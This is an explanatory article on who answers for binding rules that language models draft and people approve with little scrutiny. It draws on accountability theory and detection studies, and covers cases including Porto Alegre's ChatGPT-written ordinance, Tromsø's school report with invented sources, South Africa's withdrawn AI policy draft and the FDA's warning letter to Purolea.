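# Who Answers for Rules Drafted by AI and Approved with Little Scrutiny

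## Who is supposed to answer for a binding rule

A binding rule is a text that others must follow once somebody with the power to adopt it has done so. Examples include statutes, regulations, grant conditions and staff procedures. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, some officials and managers have used language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to write such rules. A rule is model-drafted when a language model wrote all or most of it and people then adopted it. The approver is the person or body whose signature or vote makes the draft binding, and approvers sometimes sign or vote after hardly reading the text. If the rule turns out to rest on a study that does not exist, or to leave out people it ought to protect, someone has to explain the flaw and repair it. Under law and custom, that is usually the approver, who may know very little about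 how the text was written.

### From instruction to enforcement

In an invented but ordinary case, a city housing department wants landlords to test older rented homes for lead paint. An official sends a two-line instruction to a colleague or an AI model and gets back a draft rule. A lawyer reviews it, perhaps with a building safety specialist, and the director signs it. Some months later, inspectors begin fining landlords who have not done the tests.

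The two-line instruction leaves nearly everything open. The drafter has to decide whether "rented home" includes a room that a lodger rents in the owner's house, which determines who the rule applies to. The drafter may add an exception for landlords with only one property, or may not think of it. The drafter also picks the study used to justify testing every three years instead of every ten, and a court or committee that later reviews the rule will want to know whether the study supports that choice. The lawyer and the director receive these policy decisions as finished text, and a reviewer who sees only the draft cannot tell which of them the official asked for and which the model supplied.

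Human drafters fill the same gaps, but the official can ask a colleague why lodgers are missing, and the colleague may remember a reason. A model will also give a reason when asked, but it generates that reason on the spot, and the reason may have played no part in the original draft.

The US House of Representatives tries to leave the final step in writing legislation to a person. Its current guidance lets staff use a chatbot to help write a bill but not to finalize legislation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), a Washington Post story based on internal policies and more than two dozen interviews.

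### What accountability requires

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an agency, and the forum can be a court, a legislative committee, an auditor, a professional body or the voters. A department that posts an explanation on its website, where nobody can question it, has not yet given an account in this sense.

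An accountability gap exists when a flawed rule does harm and no forum can make anyone explain it or face consequences for it. Three questions help locate the gap in a given incident.

A forum that does not know a model drafted the text will ask the wrong questions, and an approver who does not know it may give an honest but false explanation.

When a model drafts a rule in seconds, most of the human work left is checking the text, so a forum mostly has to judge who checked it and how.

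The people under a flawed rule bear its consequences in any case. The child in the lodger's room, for example, goes on living with lead paint. The remaining question is whether anyone who could have prevented the flaw also faced consequences.

In the summer of 2026, the office of Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican member of the House from Florida, filed an amendment to the annual defense bill with a summary whose first line was a garbled piece of a chatbot's reply, time stamp included. Without that slip, the public would not have known that a model had written the summary. Luna confirmed that staff use chatbots, declined to fault the staffer, and pointed out that it was legal. House rules also allowed it. A summary binds nobody, so the episode did no harm of the kind at issue here, but the same arrangements would apply to a more serious one. On paper, staff who break the House's AI rules can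 lose access to the tools, lose their jobs, or even be jailed. But The Philadelphia Inquirer found nobody who knew of a case of formal discipline, and most of the people its reporters interviewed did not know the rules. Detection depends largely on staff reporting a colleague or themselves. In Bovens's terms, the House has actors and formal consequences, but almost nothing that works as a forum.

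### Three older ideas about blame

Scholars studied missing and misplaced blame long before anyone used AI to draft regulations, and their ideas lead to different expectations about a rule that a model wrote and a person signed.

Dennis Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute in so many ways to a modern state's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top of the hierarchy or the institution as a whole, and Thompson thought that both distort the idea of responsibility. Thompson thought it better to ask whether each person helped to cause the outcome and did so voluntarily. In the housing department, the official who typed the instruction assumed that the lawyer would check the studies, the lawyer assumed that the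 official had read them, and the director relied on both. An AI model makes the problem worse because it contributes to the decision but nobody can hold it to account, and because everybody else can blame it. On this account, we should expect blame to be divided among so many contributors that nobody feels it.

*The responsibility gap* (Andreas Matthias, 2004) concerns machines that learn, and whose behavior people can therefore no longer predict. It argues that people cannot fairly answer for what such machines do, so society must either give them up, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge. Applied to a model-drafted rule, the argument would mean that nobody deserves the blame, but it fits such rules only loosely. Nobody can predict exactly what a model will write, but a finished draft does not change, and the approver can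 read every word before it binds anyone. Matthias's gap reappears only where reading is not enough, because the text is too long for the time available or because the flaw is something that is not in the text.

Madeleine Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) examines several well-known accidents in automated systems and their media coverage. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a complex automated system, the human may absorb the blame, which protects the technology's reputation "at the expense of the nearest human operator", according to a summary by EPIC, an organization for ethnographers. MIT Technology Review retells one of the cases, an aviation disaster that investigators traced to poor system design and insufficient pilot training, but for which the public blamed only the pilots. Someone is blamed in such cases, but it is the wrong person, or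 one person takes the blame for everyone. For the lead-paint rule, that might be the junior official who typed the prompt, or a director who had forty documents to sign that afternoon. The company that sold the software and the managers who cut the time for review would escape blame.

One simple reply to these worries is that whoever signs a rule answers for it, however it was drafted, and that people who know this will read before they sign. This reply has real force because it gives the forum someone to hold accountable at once, without an inquiry into who wrote what. A 2023 Massachusetts bill included a version of it. State senator Barry Finegold had used ChatGPT to help write the bill, which was meant to regulate such models, and *The Death of the Legal Author* (Rabanos and Spaić, 2026) describes a section that assigned any errors to "its human authors" and not to the language model.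 But the clause does not identify those authors, who might be Finegold, the staff, or the committee that later folded the bill into another one.

The signature also does less than it appears to. Rabanos and Spaić, two legal philosophers in Belgrade, start from the common view that law expresses what some authority intended. They accept that a language model intends nothing, and argue that its text can be law all the same, because readers can interpret a legal text without an intention behind it. If they are right, an exception that no human being ever meant can bind landlords and tenants as firmly as any other. From the signature a court can tell who adopted it. It cannot tell whether that person read the exception, knew where it came from, or had any practical way to see that it was a mistake. (How much of this the law requires of an official who adopts someone else's words is a question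 for the doctrine of delegation.)

A rule that the signer is always held responsible makes sense when a signer who takes reasonable care would find the flaw. When careful reading would not have revealed it, the same rule makes the signer the scapegoat that Elish describes.

### Invented content and silent omission

A language model can spoil a rule by putting in something false or by leaving out something that belongs there.

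The best-known kind of invented content is a citation to a source that does not exist. Models can also make up a section of a statute, a technical standard or a statistic. Congressional aides told reporters that their tools occasionally invent bills. These errors can be embarrassing, but a reviewer can deal with them one at a time. A search of a few minutes usually shows whether a reference is real, and once someone has found a fake study, nobody can defend it as a judgment call.

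Omissions are hard for a reviewer to catch because there is nothing in the text to look up. A draft rule on lead paint that never mentions lodgers reads as smoothly as one that does. To notice the omission, the lawyer would have to know already what a complete rule contains, and departments often turn to a model because nobody has the time or knowledge to write such a rule from scratch. The people left out are the most likely to notice, but they see the text only after it has taken effect, if at all. Even then, the omission may look deliberate, and two years later it may be hard to tell whether the city meant to leave lodgers out.

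This difference probably skews the public record. A journalist or an opposing lawyer can catch a fake citation in an afternoon, while an omission comes to light only after it causes harm and someone traces that harm to the drafting. The known incidents may therefore reflect which flaws are easy to prove more than which are common.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes both kinds more likely to survive review. People with this bias act on the machine's errors or miss what it left out. Researchers have tested for it in experiments on people who approve machine-written drafts.

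The models of late 2026 are much stronger than those behind most of the known incidents and should invent fewer sources, although congressional aides were still complaining of made-up bills in August 2026. Omissions may not fall as fast. A capable model can notice many gaps and ask about them, but it cannot supply a local fact that nobody gave it and that it cannot find. Reviewers also have less reason to read closely when the drafts are nearly always right.

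### How much official text models write

No one keeps a count of AI-drafted rules, so researchers infer AI use from the text with detectors, programs that classify prose as human-written or machine-written.

The best measurement of AI-generated text in official documents comes from *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026). It ran about 3,000 documents from ten US and Chinese government sources through Pangram, a commercial detector whose maker helped fund the work. The detector flagged almost nothing in documents from 2021. In those from the first months of 2026, it flagged an average of 5% of the text from US sources (margin of error 1% to 11%) and 7% from Chinese ones (2% to 12%). The Cyberspace Administration of China, which writes many of the country's rules for AI services, had one of the highest rates among the Chinese sources, at 13%, but its sample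 mixes rules with news and commentary.

Atkinson and O'Bryan got a different result from the source closest to binding rules, the Federal Register, where US agencies publish their regulations daily. They found no signal of model-drafted text in its AI-related documents. That is some evidence that model-drafted federal rules were still rare in early 2026, but it is not strong because the sample covered a single subject, the researchers cut off about a third of the documents at 50,000 characters, and a detector can miss a model's draft that a person has rewritten.

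Figures for the web as a whole are consistent with this. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that one in four crawlable pages had AI-generated text in August 2026. Pew Research Center sampled English-language pages of all ages and found significant signs of AI authorship in one in ten in July. Pew found a rate ten times as high on .com addresses as on .gov addresses, which puts official US sites at roughly 1%.

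AI-generated writing seems to be far more common in the text surrounding rules than in the rules themselves. In *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Nicholas Decker ran the Congressional Record and every bill from two Congresses through Pangram, an AI detector. Pangram flagged about a quarter of recent submissions to the Record as AI-generated, but most of these were written tributes and commentary. It flagged 26% of such "extensions of remarks" and 3% of floor speeches. Decker found no change in what substantive bills proposed. Em-dashes, which AI models favor, have also become more common in congressional press releases. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) found that the share with at least one rose from about 13% to 24.8%, although the study did not meet the full decision rule it had set in advance.

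People's accounts of their own work suggest that detectors miss some AI drafting. A Republican aide told the Post about using Microsoft's Copilot to write appropriations amendments, and Amber Hulse, a South Dakota state senator, writes legislation with AI. Pluribus News (2025) reported that 44% of US state legislative staff said in 2025 that they used AI tools in legislative work, up from 20% a year earlier, and that most states had no official policy on it.

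Much less is known about companies, whose internal procedures outsiders seldom see. In a 2026 survey by NAVEX, a vendor of compliance software, 27% of respondents said they used AI for "policy administration", which includes much besides drafting. Corporate press releases are easier to study, and an estimated 24% or so of those on the main US release services were AI-generated by 2024. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that the method behind this estimate overshot by about three percentage points in tests on mixtures of human and AI text in known proportions.

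For parliaments, the most careful work is *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, by Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026). They trained a simple classifier, whose word weights readers can inspect, on texts from before the chatbot era and machine-written versions of the same texts, then applied it to nearly 18,000 newer ones. Judging whole texts, the classifier flagged as machine-written 6.5% of Swedish parliamentary motions from the 2025–26 session and 2.1% of British ministers' and members' written statements from 2026. When a single suspicious paragraph was enough, the shares were 9.4% and 15.5%, but that looser test also flagged 2.4% of British statements from 2021, when the true figure was almost certainly zero. They also searched all the texts for mentions of a chatbot or language model, read those that had one, and found none that disclosed a model's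 help in writing it. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world body of national parliaments, recommends that parliaments label AI-assisted documents with the tool and its version.

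## Porto Alegre, Tromsø and South Africa: public texts whose machine drafting came out late

The parliamentary texts that Suvanto and colleagues searched contained no disclosure of a model's help, so outsiders could only estimate how often members had used one. In three other cases the public learned of a model's use, but only after officials had voted on the text or published it. A city councilor in Brazil disclosed it voluntarily. In Norway and South Africa, readers looked up the sources and found that some did not exist. Only the Brazilian text became a binding rule. The other two were out for public comment, one as the evidence for closing schools and the other as a draft national policy.

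### A water-meter ordinance in Porto Alegre

In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a councilor in the southern Brazilian city of Porto Alegre, asked ChatGPT to write a bill about stolen water meters. His prompt of about 250 characters requested a municipal law, coming from the council and not the executive, that would forbid the Municipal Water and Sewage Department to charge property owners for replacing stolen meters. ChatGPT produced the text in 15 seconds. Rosário later gave the prompt to The Washington Post, and *Brazil*, from Scottish Legal News, reprints it.

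This instruction was more specific than the housing department's two lines about lead paint, as it named the agency, the conduct to forbid and the people to protect. Even so, according to Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024), ChatGPT added a clause that freed the owner from paying the water bill until the department had replaced the meter. This costs the department money and gives it a reason to replace the meter quickly. Rosário had not asked for the clause, but he liked it and kept it, "even though it wasn't mine".

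He then submitted the text unchanged to his 35 colleagues without telling them where it came from, as he told the Associated Press in a report that The Independent carried. Several committees examined the bill, according to The Brasilians' *Porto Alegre Passes Law 100% Written by ChatGPT*, and in October all 36 councilors voted for it. The mayor signed it, and it took effect on November 23. Six days later, as Business Insider reported, Rosário announced on X that ChatGPT had written it. He said he wanted to start a debate and that the council would never have voted on the proposal if he had told them earlier.

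The council's president, Hamilton Sossmeier, told the news outlet G1 that he found the episode strange and a "dangerous precedent", but conceded that no law prohibited approving such a text. Global Voices also found nothing in Brazilian law against AI-written rules. The disclosure therefore gave nobody legal grounds to challenge the ordinance, because the vote and the mayor's signature had made it law regardless of who wrote it.

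Rabanos and Spaić's argument would predict this result, although one person did notice the extra clause and decide that he wanted it. The other councilors and the mayor adopted it mistakenly believing it was a colleague's idea, and they could not have known that a chatbot had suggested it.

As far as is known, Rosário was the only person involved who knew about the machine drafting before November 29. He had read the text closely enough to form a view of the added clause, and the committees checked it as they would have checked any councilor's bill. Nobody seems to have faced any consequences. Rosário had broken no rule, and the ordinance did no reported harm. If the exemption from water bills proves expensive, the department and its other customers will pay for it, and few of them will ask where it came from.

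### A school report in Tromsø

Tromsø, a municipality in northern Norway, was in serious financial trouble by late 2024 and had to cut several hundred million kroner. Its council had decided in October 2021 that it wanted fewer, larger schools. On February 18, 2025, the municipal director, who heads the administration, released a proposal to reorganize schools and kindergartens for public comment, with a background report on the evidence. The local newspaper iTromsø reported that eight schools would close. The proposal, Tromsø kommune (2025), gives as reasons that the municipality had 35 schools and that those in outlying districts were using 46% of their capacity. It describes the underlying study as based on research, other municipalities' experience and extensive analysis of local conditions.

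Teacher-education staff at the University of Tromsø set out to write a response and could not find several of the works in the report's reference list. They alerted the press, and iTromsø first reported the story on March 27. iTromsø's own account, by Giske, Skog and colleagues (2026), in *Skolen min* ("My School"), describes how reporters searched library catalogs and the national research register. They also telephoned researchers cited in the report, who said that the references and quotations did not exist.

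Counts of the fake sources differ. The newspaper ran the report through ZeroGPT, a commercial detector, which classed 9 of the report's 18 references as AI-generated. *Evaluering av bruk av kunstig intelligens i Tromsø kommune* (2025), by PwC, the consultancy the municipality hired in April to review the affair, names seven invented sources. Seven is the better figure because it counts specific works rather than a detector's guesses, and the newspaper found that ZeroGPT handled Norwegian poorly.

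PwC also reconstructed how the sources got into the chapter on research. Somebody in the project asked ChatGPT to summarize an existing text on school size and then asked it for sources. Some of the publications it cited did not exist. The municipality had adopted an AI policy in September 2024 that told staff never to trust AI text without checking it, and to label any text that no human had reviewed. But it had trained nobody in the policy, and employees mostly used ChatGPT through private accounts.

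Several people could have stopped the error. Someone had left a comment in the working document asking whether an AI had generated the sources, and iTromsø later reported that a warning about them came two months before publication. The working group told PwC that it had started but not finished checking the reference list, partly because managers had moved the deadline forward by two days. The municipal director and the education director received the documents on a Friday, and the municipality presented them to its unit heads the following Monday. Each writer was responsible for checking their own text, but no single person was responsible for the whole. This is Thompson's problem of many hands, except that here someone had raised the right question and it was not clearly anyone's job to answer it.

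It is harder to tell whether the invented sources affected the municipality's proposal. PwC concluded that they did not, because the council had already chosen fewer and larger schools in 2021. That decision reasonably explains why the proposal favored closures, but it did not name these eight schools, so it does not explain why the proposal did. PwC also could not tell from the documents what had been decisive for the proposed structure.

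The municipality refused to release the chat logs, and iTromsø appealed for months until the state's regional governor ruled that Norway's freedom of information law covers them. According to Giske and colleagues, the several hundred pages show the project leader instructing ChatGPT not to check text and sources, and iTromsø ran one story under a headline about an employee asking it which schools could close. The newspaper's account describes the report in one place as wholly generated with ChatGPT and in another as partly generated, while PwC described a much narrower use. Neither source is disinterested. PwC was working for the municipality, looked at systems and not individuals, and did not independently verify what people told it. The newspaper was presenting its own scoop for a journalism award. The logs establish that ChatGPT's role went beyond the reference list, but asking a chatbot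 which schools to close does not prove that its answer determined the choice.

The municipality halted the consultation and withdrew the case, so the council never voted on it. Kari Henriksen, the director for children, education and culture, resigned, saying in Digi.no's *Kommunetopp må gå av etter KI-skandale i Tromsø* that a leader must take responsibility for errors in their area. Giske and colleagues list the departure of the municipal director, Stig Tore Johnsen, among the results of the scandal. But a second journalists' account, published by SKUP (2026), Norway's foundation for investigative journalism, ties his departure to an investigation of municipal contracts. The reporters found that affair while looking into who wrote the school report. Johnsen's departure is therefore weak evidence that anyone loses a top job over invented references.

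The project leader, who had delivered the report, was at the center of the press coverage. The newspaper says it chose to concentrate on the senior managers and failures in the system. One newsroom's editorial choice therefore produced the reverse of Elish's moral crumple zone.

### South Africa's draft AI policy

South Africa's Cabinet approved a draft National Artificial Intelligence Policy for public comment on March 25, 2026. SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) reports this decision together with a special sitting on April 1. The government published the draft in the official gazette on April 10 and gave the public until June 10 to respond. On April 24 the organization Article One wrote to the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, about problems in the draft. The news site News24 reported on April 25 that some of the draft's sources were fictitious, and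 Malatsi withdrew it the next day, sixteen days after publication. Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* reports that at least six of the 67 references in the 86-page document were fictitious.

Malatsi said that the failure "has compromised the integrity and credibility of the draft policy" and promised "consequence management" for the people responsible for drafting and quality control. An internal inquiry had confirmed that the sources were fictitious, but the use of AI was an inference at that point, and Malatsi called AI-generated citations only "the most plausible explanation".

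By May 1, the department had placed two unnamed officials on precautionary suspension (Moyo, 2026, *Two officials suspended over botched draft AI policy*). On May 26, its director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, told a parliamentary committee that the two had acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the document without disclosing it. Jordan-Dyani traced the references to a document from Chile that officials had translated from Spanish. But when the committee's chair asked whether the fake sources had entered the policy from that document, Jordan-Dyani would not confirm it because the investigation was still under way. The origin of the invented references therefore remains an inference.

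Malatsi told the committee that nobody had disclosed the use of AI, and that the department learned of it only when News24's story prompted internal checks. By then the draft had passed through internal review and the Cabinet. Malatsi later said "We didn't interrogate the bibliography", a remark Whitehead (2026) used as a headline in September. That month, *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026) quoted Malatsi as saying that his side had given the department "very, very robust" feedback from the first draft on. The two remarks are compatible, because a minister's office reads a draft policy for its positions and assumes that somebody else has read the footnotes.

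The South African case came closest of the three to accountability in Bovens's sense. The committee had invited the department "to account" for the withdrawal and for the discipline to follow, and members pressed it on whether the explanation could end with two officials when so many others had handled the text. Malatsi agreed that there was "both a systems challenge and equally a people challenge", and Jordan-Dyani denied looking for scapegoats. ITWeb reported that the committee was not satisfied. Six months later, officials told the same committee that they had no mandate to brief it on the new draft (Whitehead, 2026, *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*).

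The two officials' suspension is not a finding of guilt. In May the director-general expected disciplinary hearings to begin within weeks and the process to end within 60 days. Malatsi stayed in office. SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026) reported the Cabinet's agreement on June 5, and ITWeb (2026) dates the formal notice to June 12. A panel of seven unpaid outside experts is now advising on a redraft. The department first planned to publish it for comment in January 2027, and Malatsi has since promised to get it to the Cabinet by the end of March. The handful of bad references will delay the country's rules on AI by about a year.

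A second South African ministry, the Department of Home Affairs, found apparent AI inventions among the references appended to a white paper on citizenship and immigration that the Cabinet had already approved. According to its *Home Affairs suspends two officials over use of AI "hallucinations"*, the department suspended a chief director and a director. It also hired two law firms, one to run the disciplinary process and the other to review every policy document, including those nobody had complained about, that it had produced since November 30, 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT.

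### What the reference lists gave away

Outsiders exposed the use of AI in the Tromsø report 37 days after publication, and in the South African draft about two weeks after publication. No outsider exposed it in the Porto Alegre ordinance, and without Rosário's post it might still be unknown.

Both of the texts that outsiders caught had reference lists that anyone could check. Both were also out for public comment, which gave the people best placed to check them a reason to do so. The university staff in Tromsø found the problem while preparing a formal response. Conditions attached to US federal grants have also cited nonexistent studies, and there the people with a reason to check were those who had to comply.

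An ordinance usually gives orders and cites no studies, and an order cannot be false in the way a citation can. A comparable test of Rosário's text would have meant asking whether the department could afford to supply free water while it replaced meters, how an owner should prove a theft, and whether a tenant who pays the bill would get the exemption. These are matters of judgment, so a councilor who disliked the answers could have voted against the bill but could not have shown that anything was wrong with it. The answers also would not have shown that a machine drafted it.

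In Tromsø, fake sources also seem to have done more to stop the consultation than weak analysis did. At public meetings in March 2025, before anyone had exposed the fake sources, many parents and school employees told iTromsø's reporters that the report had a poor factual basis and thin analysis. The consultation continued until the references turned out to be fake. Journalists went through the rest of the report only after that, and reported about a hundred calculation errors and whole pages copied from older reports without credit. Experts consulted by the newspaper also criticized the report for using smooth policy language without analyzing local conditions, which was more or less what the parents had said.

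Organizations should respond to such cases by checking their references, but doing so will not catch a text like the one in Porto Alegre. As models invent fewer sources, outsiders will also lose the clue that revealed machine drafting in two of these cases.

### Other people's words, before chatbots

Rosário's defenders can reply that legislators have always passed texts they did not write. Ministers sign what civil servants draft, and members of parliament vote on bills prepared by a drafting office. On this view, ChatGPT is another uncredited drafter, and all that matters is whether the elected person takes responsibility for the text. Rosário made a similar argument, telling reporters that ChatGPT works from laws already on the internet.

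The best evidence for the objection comes from US state legislatures, where interest groups write "model bills" for lawmakers to introduce as their own. For *Copy, Paste, Legislate* (2019), reporters at USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity used software to compare state bills with known models. They found at least 10,000 bills over eight years that were almost entirely copied, of which more than 2,100 became law. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014), found that lawmakers short of time and staff relied more on models from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group of conservative state legislators and companies. The same shortage makes a chatbot attractive, and Porto Alegre's council arguably did only what thousands of American legislators had already done.

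If hidden authorship was a problem when lobbyists did the drafting, its long history does not excuse it now. One bill in the 2019 investigation had a title that promised transparency about asbestos claims, but the companies facing those claims had written it to make suing them harder. The reporters treated the practice as a scandal because sponsors often had not told voters whose text they were carrying, or did not know themselves.

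The differences between human drafters and chatbots do not all favor the human. Unlike a lobbyist, a model has no stake in who pays for a water meter. A group that leaves victims out of a bill generally does so on purpose, and a bill from ChatGPT is unlikely to contain a clause meant to benefit a client unless the person writing the prompt wants one. In that respect, Rosário's colleagues were arguably safer with a chatbot's text than with one from a meter manufacturer.

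They lost a way to investigate. When readers know that an industry wrote a bill, the same interest that makes them distrust it helps them find the slant. A model's omissions follow no motive that could guide a reader. A committee can also summon the industry group's lawyer and ask why a definition is so narrow, and the lawyer will know. When Porto Alegre's council wanted to know why the ordinance suspended the water bill, no one could have told it more than that Rosário liked the idea.

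Copied text can also be traced. The 2019 investigation worked because the same sentences appeared in state after state and the reporters had the originals for comparison. A chatbot writes a new text for each request, so there is no original to match. A detector such as Pangram can estimate whether a machine wrote a passage, but it cannot show what the sponsor asked for or which clauses went beyond the request. In Porto Alegre only the prompt showed that, and it is public because Rosário chose to share it. In Tromsø a newspaper got the equivalent only after months of appeals.

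### An announced plan in the United Arab Emirates

Unlike Rosário, the United Arab Emirates announced AI's role in advance. In April 2025 its Cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office to bring AI into lawmaking. The Financial Times reported that the government planned to use AI to help write new laws and to review and amend existing ones, and expected this to make the process 70% faster. In June the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said that a national AI system would become an advisory member of the Cabinet from January 2026. These statements of intent do not establish that the system has drafted any law now in force.

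This openness removes the problem that Rosário created for the council. Officials who review an Emirati bill know that a model may have written it and can read it with that in mind, and no minister will have to call AI drafting "the most plausible explanation" for a mistake. Openness does much less for the other two questions. Drafting that is 70% faster gives reviewers more text to check, unless the government adds more reviewers. The Federal National Council, the country's closest equivalent to a parliament, can discuss bills and recommend changes but cannot block them, so the Cabinet that promotes the system is also the main body that would have to find faults in its work. People subject to a particular law also cannot learn from a general announcement which of its clauses a model proposed, a detail that proposals for recording authorship are meant to preserve.

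## Purolea Cosmetics Lab: manufacturing procedures written by AI agents

Outsiders seldom see companies' internal procedures, but drug makers in the United States have to open theirs to inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines. During an inspection in October 2025, Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, told FDA investigators that it had used AI agents to write its manufacturing rules. An agent is a language model that can carry out tasks of several steps on its own.

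### The inspection and what followed

FDA investigators inspected the plant from October 28 to 30. The main account of their findings is the FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter the agency sent to the firm's owner and president on April 2. A warning letter lists violations and demands that the company correct them. This one gives the agency's view, which no court has tested, and the firm's explanations are public only in the FDA's paraphrase.

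According to the letter, the firm said it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA regulations. The agents created its drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records. A specification sets the limits that an ingredient or product must meet. A master production record is the full recipe and instructions for a product, which staff copy for every batch. All three are binding rules inside a factory.

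The investigators also found that Purolea had sold its drugs without first validating the process for making them. Validating a process means gathering evidence that, when followed as written, it reliably makes a product that meets its specifications. For an ointment, that might mean making several full batches and testing samples from different parts of the mixing tank. Without validation, a manufacturer that tests one tube and gets a good result has little basis for assuming the next tube is also good.

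When the investigators raised the point, the firm replied that it had not known of the requirement because its AI agent, in the FDA's paraphrase, "never told you it was required". Nobody has published the firm's own words, but some commentary has since turned the paraphrase into a direct quotation. *What You're Not Told by AI—and the Consequences*, David Hubmayr's article on the blog of the pharmaceutical engineering society ISPE, opens with "The AI never told us it was required".

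Purolea had stopped making drugs by the time of the letter and had promised to stop distributing them. It had also answered the investigators' initial list of problems, but the FDA called the answer inadequate because no documents supported it. Some unexpired products were still on the market, so the agency asked how the firm would verify that they met their specifications. It gave the firm 15 working days to reply. If Purolea resumes making drugs, it must tell the FDA first, and an authorized person in its quality unit must review and clear anything an AI agent produces for its manufacturing controls.

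The FDA reported no injuries. The owner knew that AI agents had drafted the rules, but customers had no way of knowing. The business lost its production. The company that supplied the AI agent has faced no public consequences, and because the FDA blacked out a few words next to its mentions of the agent, the public does not know which product it was.

### Why the tool was no excuse

The rules that the FDA applied date from 1978. Section 211.22 of the agency's regulations, which the government publishes online in the eCFR as *Responsibilities of quality control unit*, requires every drug maker to have a quality control unit, which can be a department or a single person. Paragraph (c) makes this unit responsible for approving or rejecting all procedures and specifications that affect a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. Section 211.100, in the eCFR's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice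 for Finished Pharmaceuticals*, requires written procedures for controlling production. The departments concerned must draft, review and approve these procedures, and then the quality unit must review and approve them.

The FDA told Purolea that a firm using AI to help create documents "must review the AI generated documents to ensure they were accurate", and it treated the failure to do so as a violation of section 211.22(c). BioPharm International's *What FDA's AI Warning Letter Tells Us About GMP Accountability* (2026) points out that the agency did not need a special rule about AI to reach this finding.

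The missing review was itself the violation, so the FDA did not need to quote any errors from the AI-written documents, and it quoted none. In Tromsø and South Africa, by contrast, probably nobody would have asked who had read the text if every reference had been real.

The regulations also put the burden of proof on the company. A drug maker must keep its required records readily available to inspectors, who may copy them. Under the eCFR's *Master production and control records*, one person must sign each master record by hand, and a second must independently check and sign it. An inspector can therefore question both signers. A firm that cannot show a proper review is in violation whatever the model wrote, so an FDA inspector does not need chat logs like the ones iTromsø had to fight for.

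Purolea's explanation worked against it because it amounted to admitting that nobody at the firm had compared the AI's work with the law. The FDA treats outside contractors similarly, regarding them as "extensions of the manufacturer", and it reminded the owner that she was responsible for her drugs whatever agreements she had made with others. In *FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis likewise told companies that they remain fully responsible for what AI produces.

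The FDA's letter to Purolea demanded that a qualified human check the AI's output. Exponent (2026), a consultancy, reported that the FDA had said firms must validate any AI system they use, meaning that they must test the tool itself, but the letter does not say that. Under the letter's requirement, a firm that buys a thoroughly tested AI system still has to read what it writes.

However, the arrangement catches nothing until an inspector arrives. By then Purolea had already sold its products, and the letter came five months later. Section 211.22(c) mentions only approving and rejecting, and the FDA added the duty to check for accuracy when it applied the paragraph to AI. If someone at Purolea had signed every page without reading it, investigators would have had to find out by asking questions. NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse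 of AI* (2026) quotes Asa Waldstein, a compliance consultant, who advises that staff should be able to defend the "what and why" of such documents. An inspector who demands that explanation, and whose agency can act on a poor one, is a forum in Bovens's sense.

The FDA does not appear to have sent another letter like Purolea's by early December 2026. NutraIngredients counted the Purolea letter as the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI, but according to Morgan Lewis the earlier ones dealt with whether an AI product was itself a medical device. Exponent was still calling the Purolea letter the first of its kind in September. A single letter to a plant with so many other problems is weak evidence of how the agency would treat an otherwise well-run company whose quality unit signs AI drafts too quickly.

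### What the AI caused and what it did not

Much of what the investigators found had nothing to do with AI. They saw insects, filth, leaves and clutter, and a loading dock door that exposed the manufacturing area to the outdoors when open. Purolea released products without testing them for harmful microorganisms. It relied on its suppliers' certificates without establishing that the suppliers' tests were reliable. It sold products for shingles and genital herpes that the FDA considers unapproved new drugs. The FDA never wrote that Purolea lacked a quality unit, but the unit did not ensure that anyone reviewed batch records before the firm released products.

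AI may have contributed to some of these failures. A specification lists the limits a product has to meet, and an AI agent wrote Purolea's specifications. If the agent left out the limits for microorganisms, staff may have skipped the test because no document required it. The FDA did not make this connection, though, and firms also skip tests that their own documents require.

The missing validation is the only failure that anyone has tied directly to AI, and the evidence for the link is the firm's own excuse. In this case the agent had advised the firm as well as drafting procedures. A reviewer can check a draft procedure against the regulations, but has no text to check when the agent's advice leaves out a requirement.

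It is also unclear whether the agent made a mistake, because nobody has published what Purolea asked it. An agent asked for a mixing procedure may write a good one without mentioning that someone must later validate the process. Section 211.100 does not contain the word "validation". The FDA reads the duty into the section's requirement for procedures "designed to assure" a drug's quality, and the duty is a little more explicit in section 211.110. Anyone trained in drug manufacturing knows about validation, and a capable model would almost certainly have explained it if Purolea had known enough to ask.

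Hubmayr attributes the episode to automation bias, arguing that people relax when a text looks complete and professional. That may have played a part, but it is Hubmayr's inference. Automation bias weakens a review, and the FDA found no sign that Purolea had reviewed the documents at all. Hubmayr also suggests that nobody at the firm knew the rules well enough to recognize an error, which fits better. Similarly, an attorney in Eglovitch (2026), *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*, said that manufacturers should not depend on AI without properly understanding the manufacturing rules.

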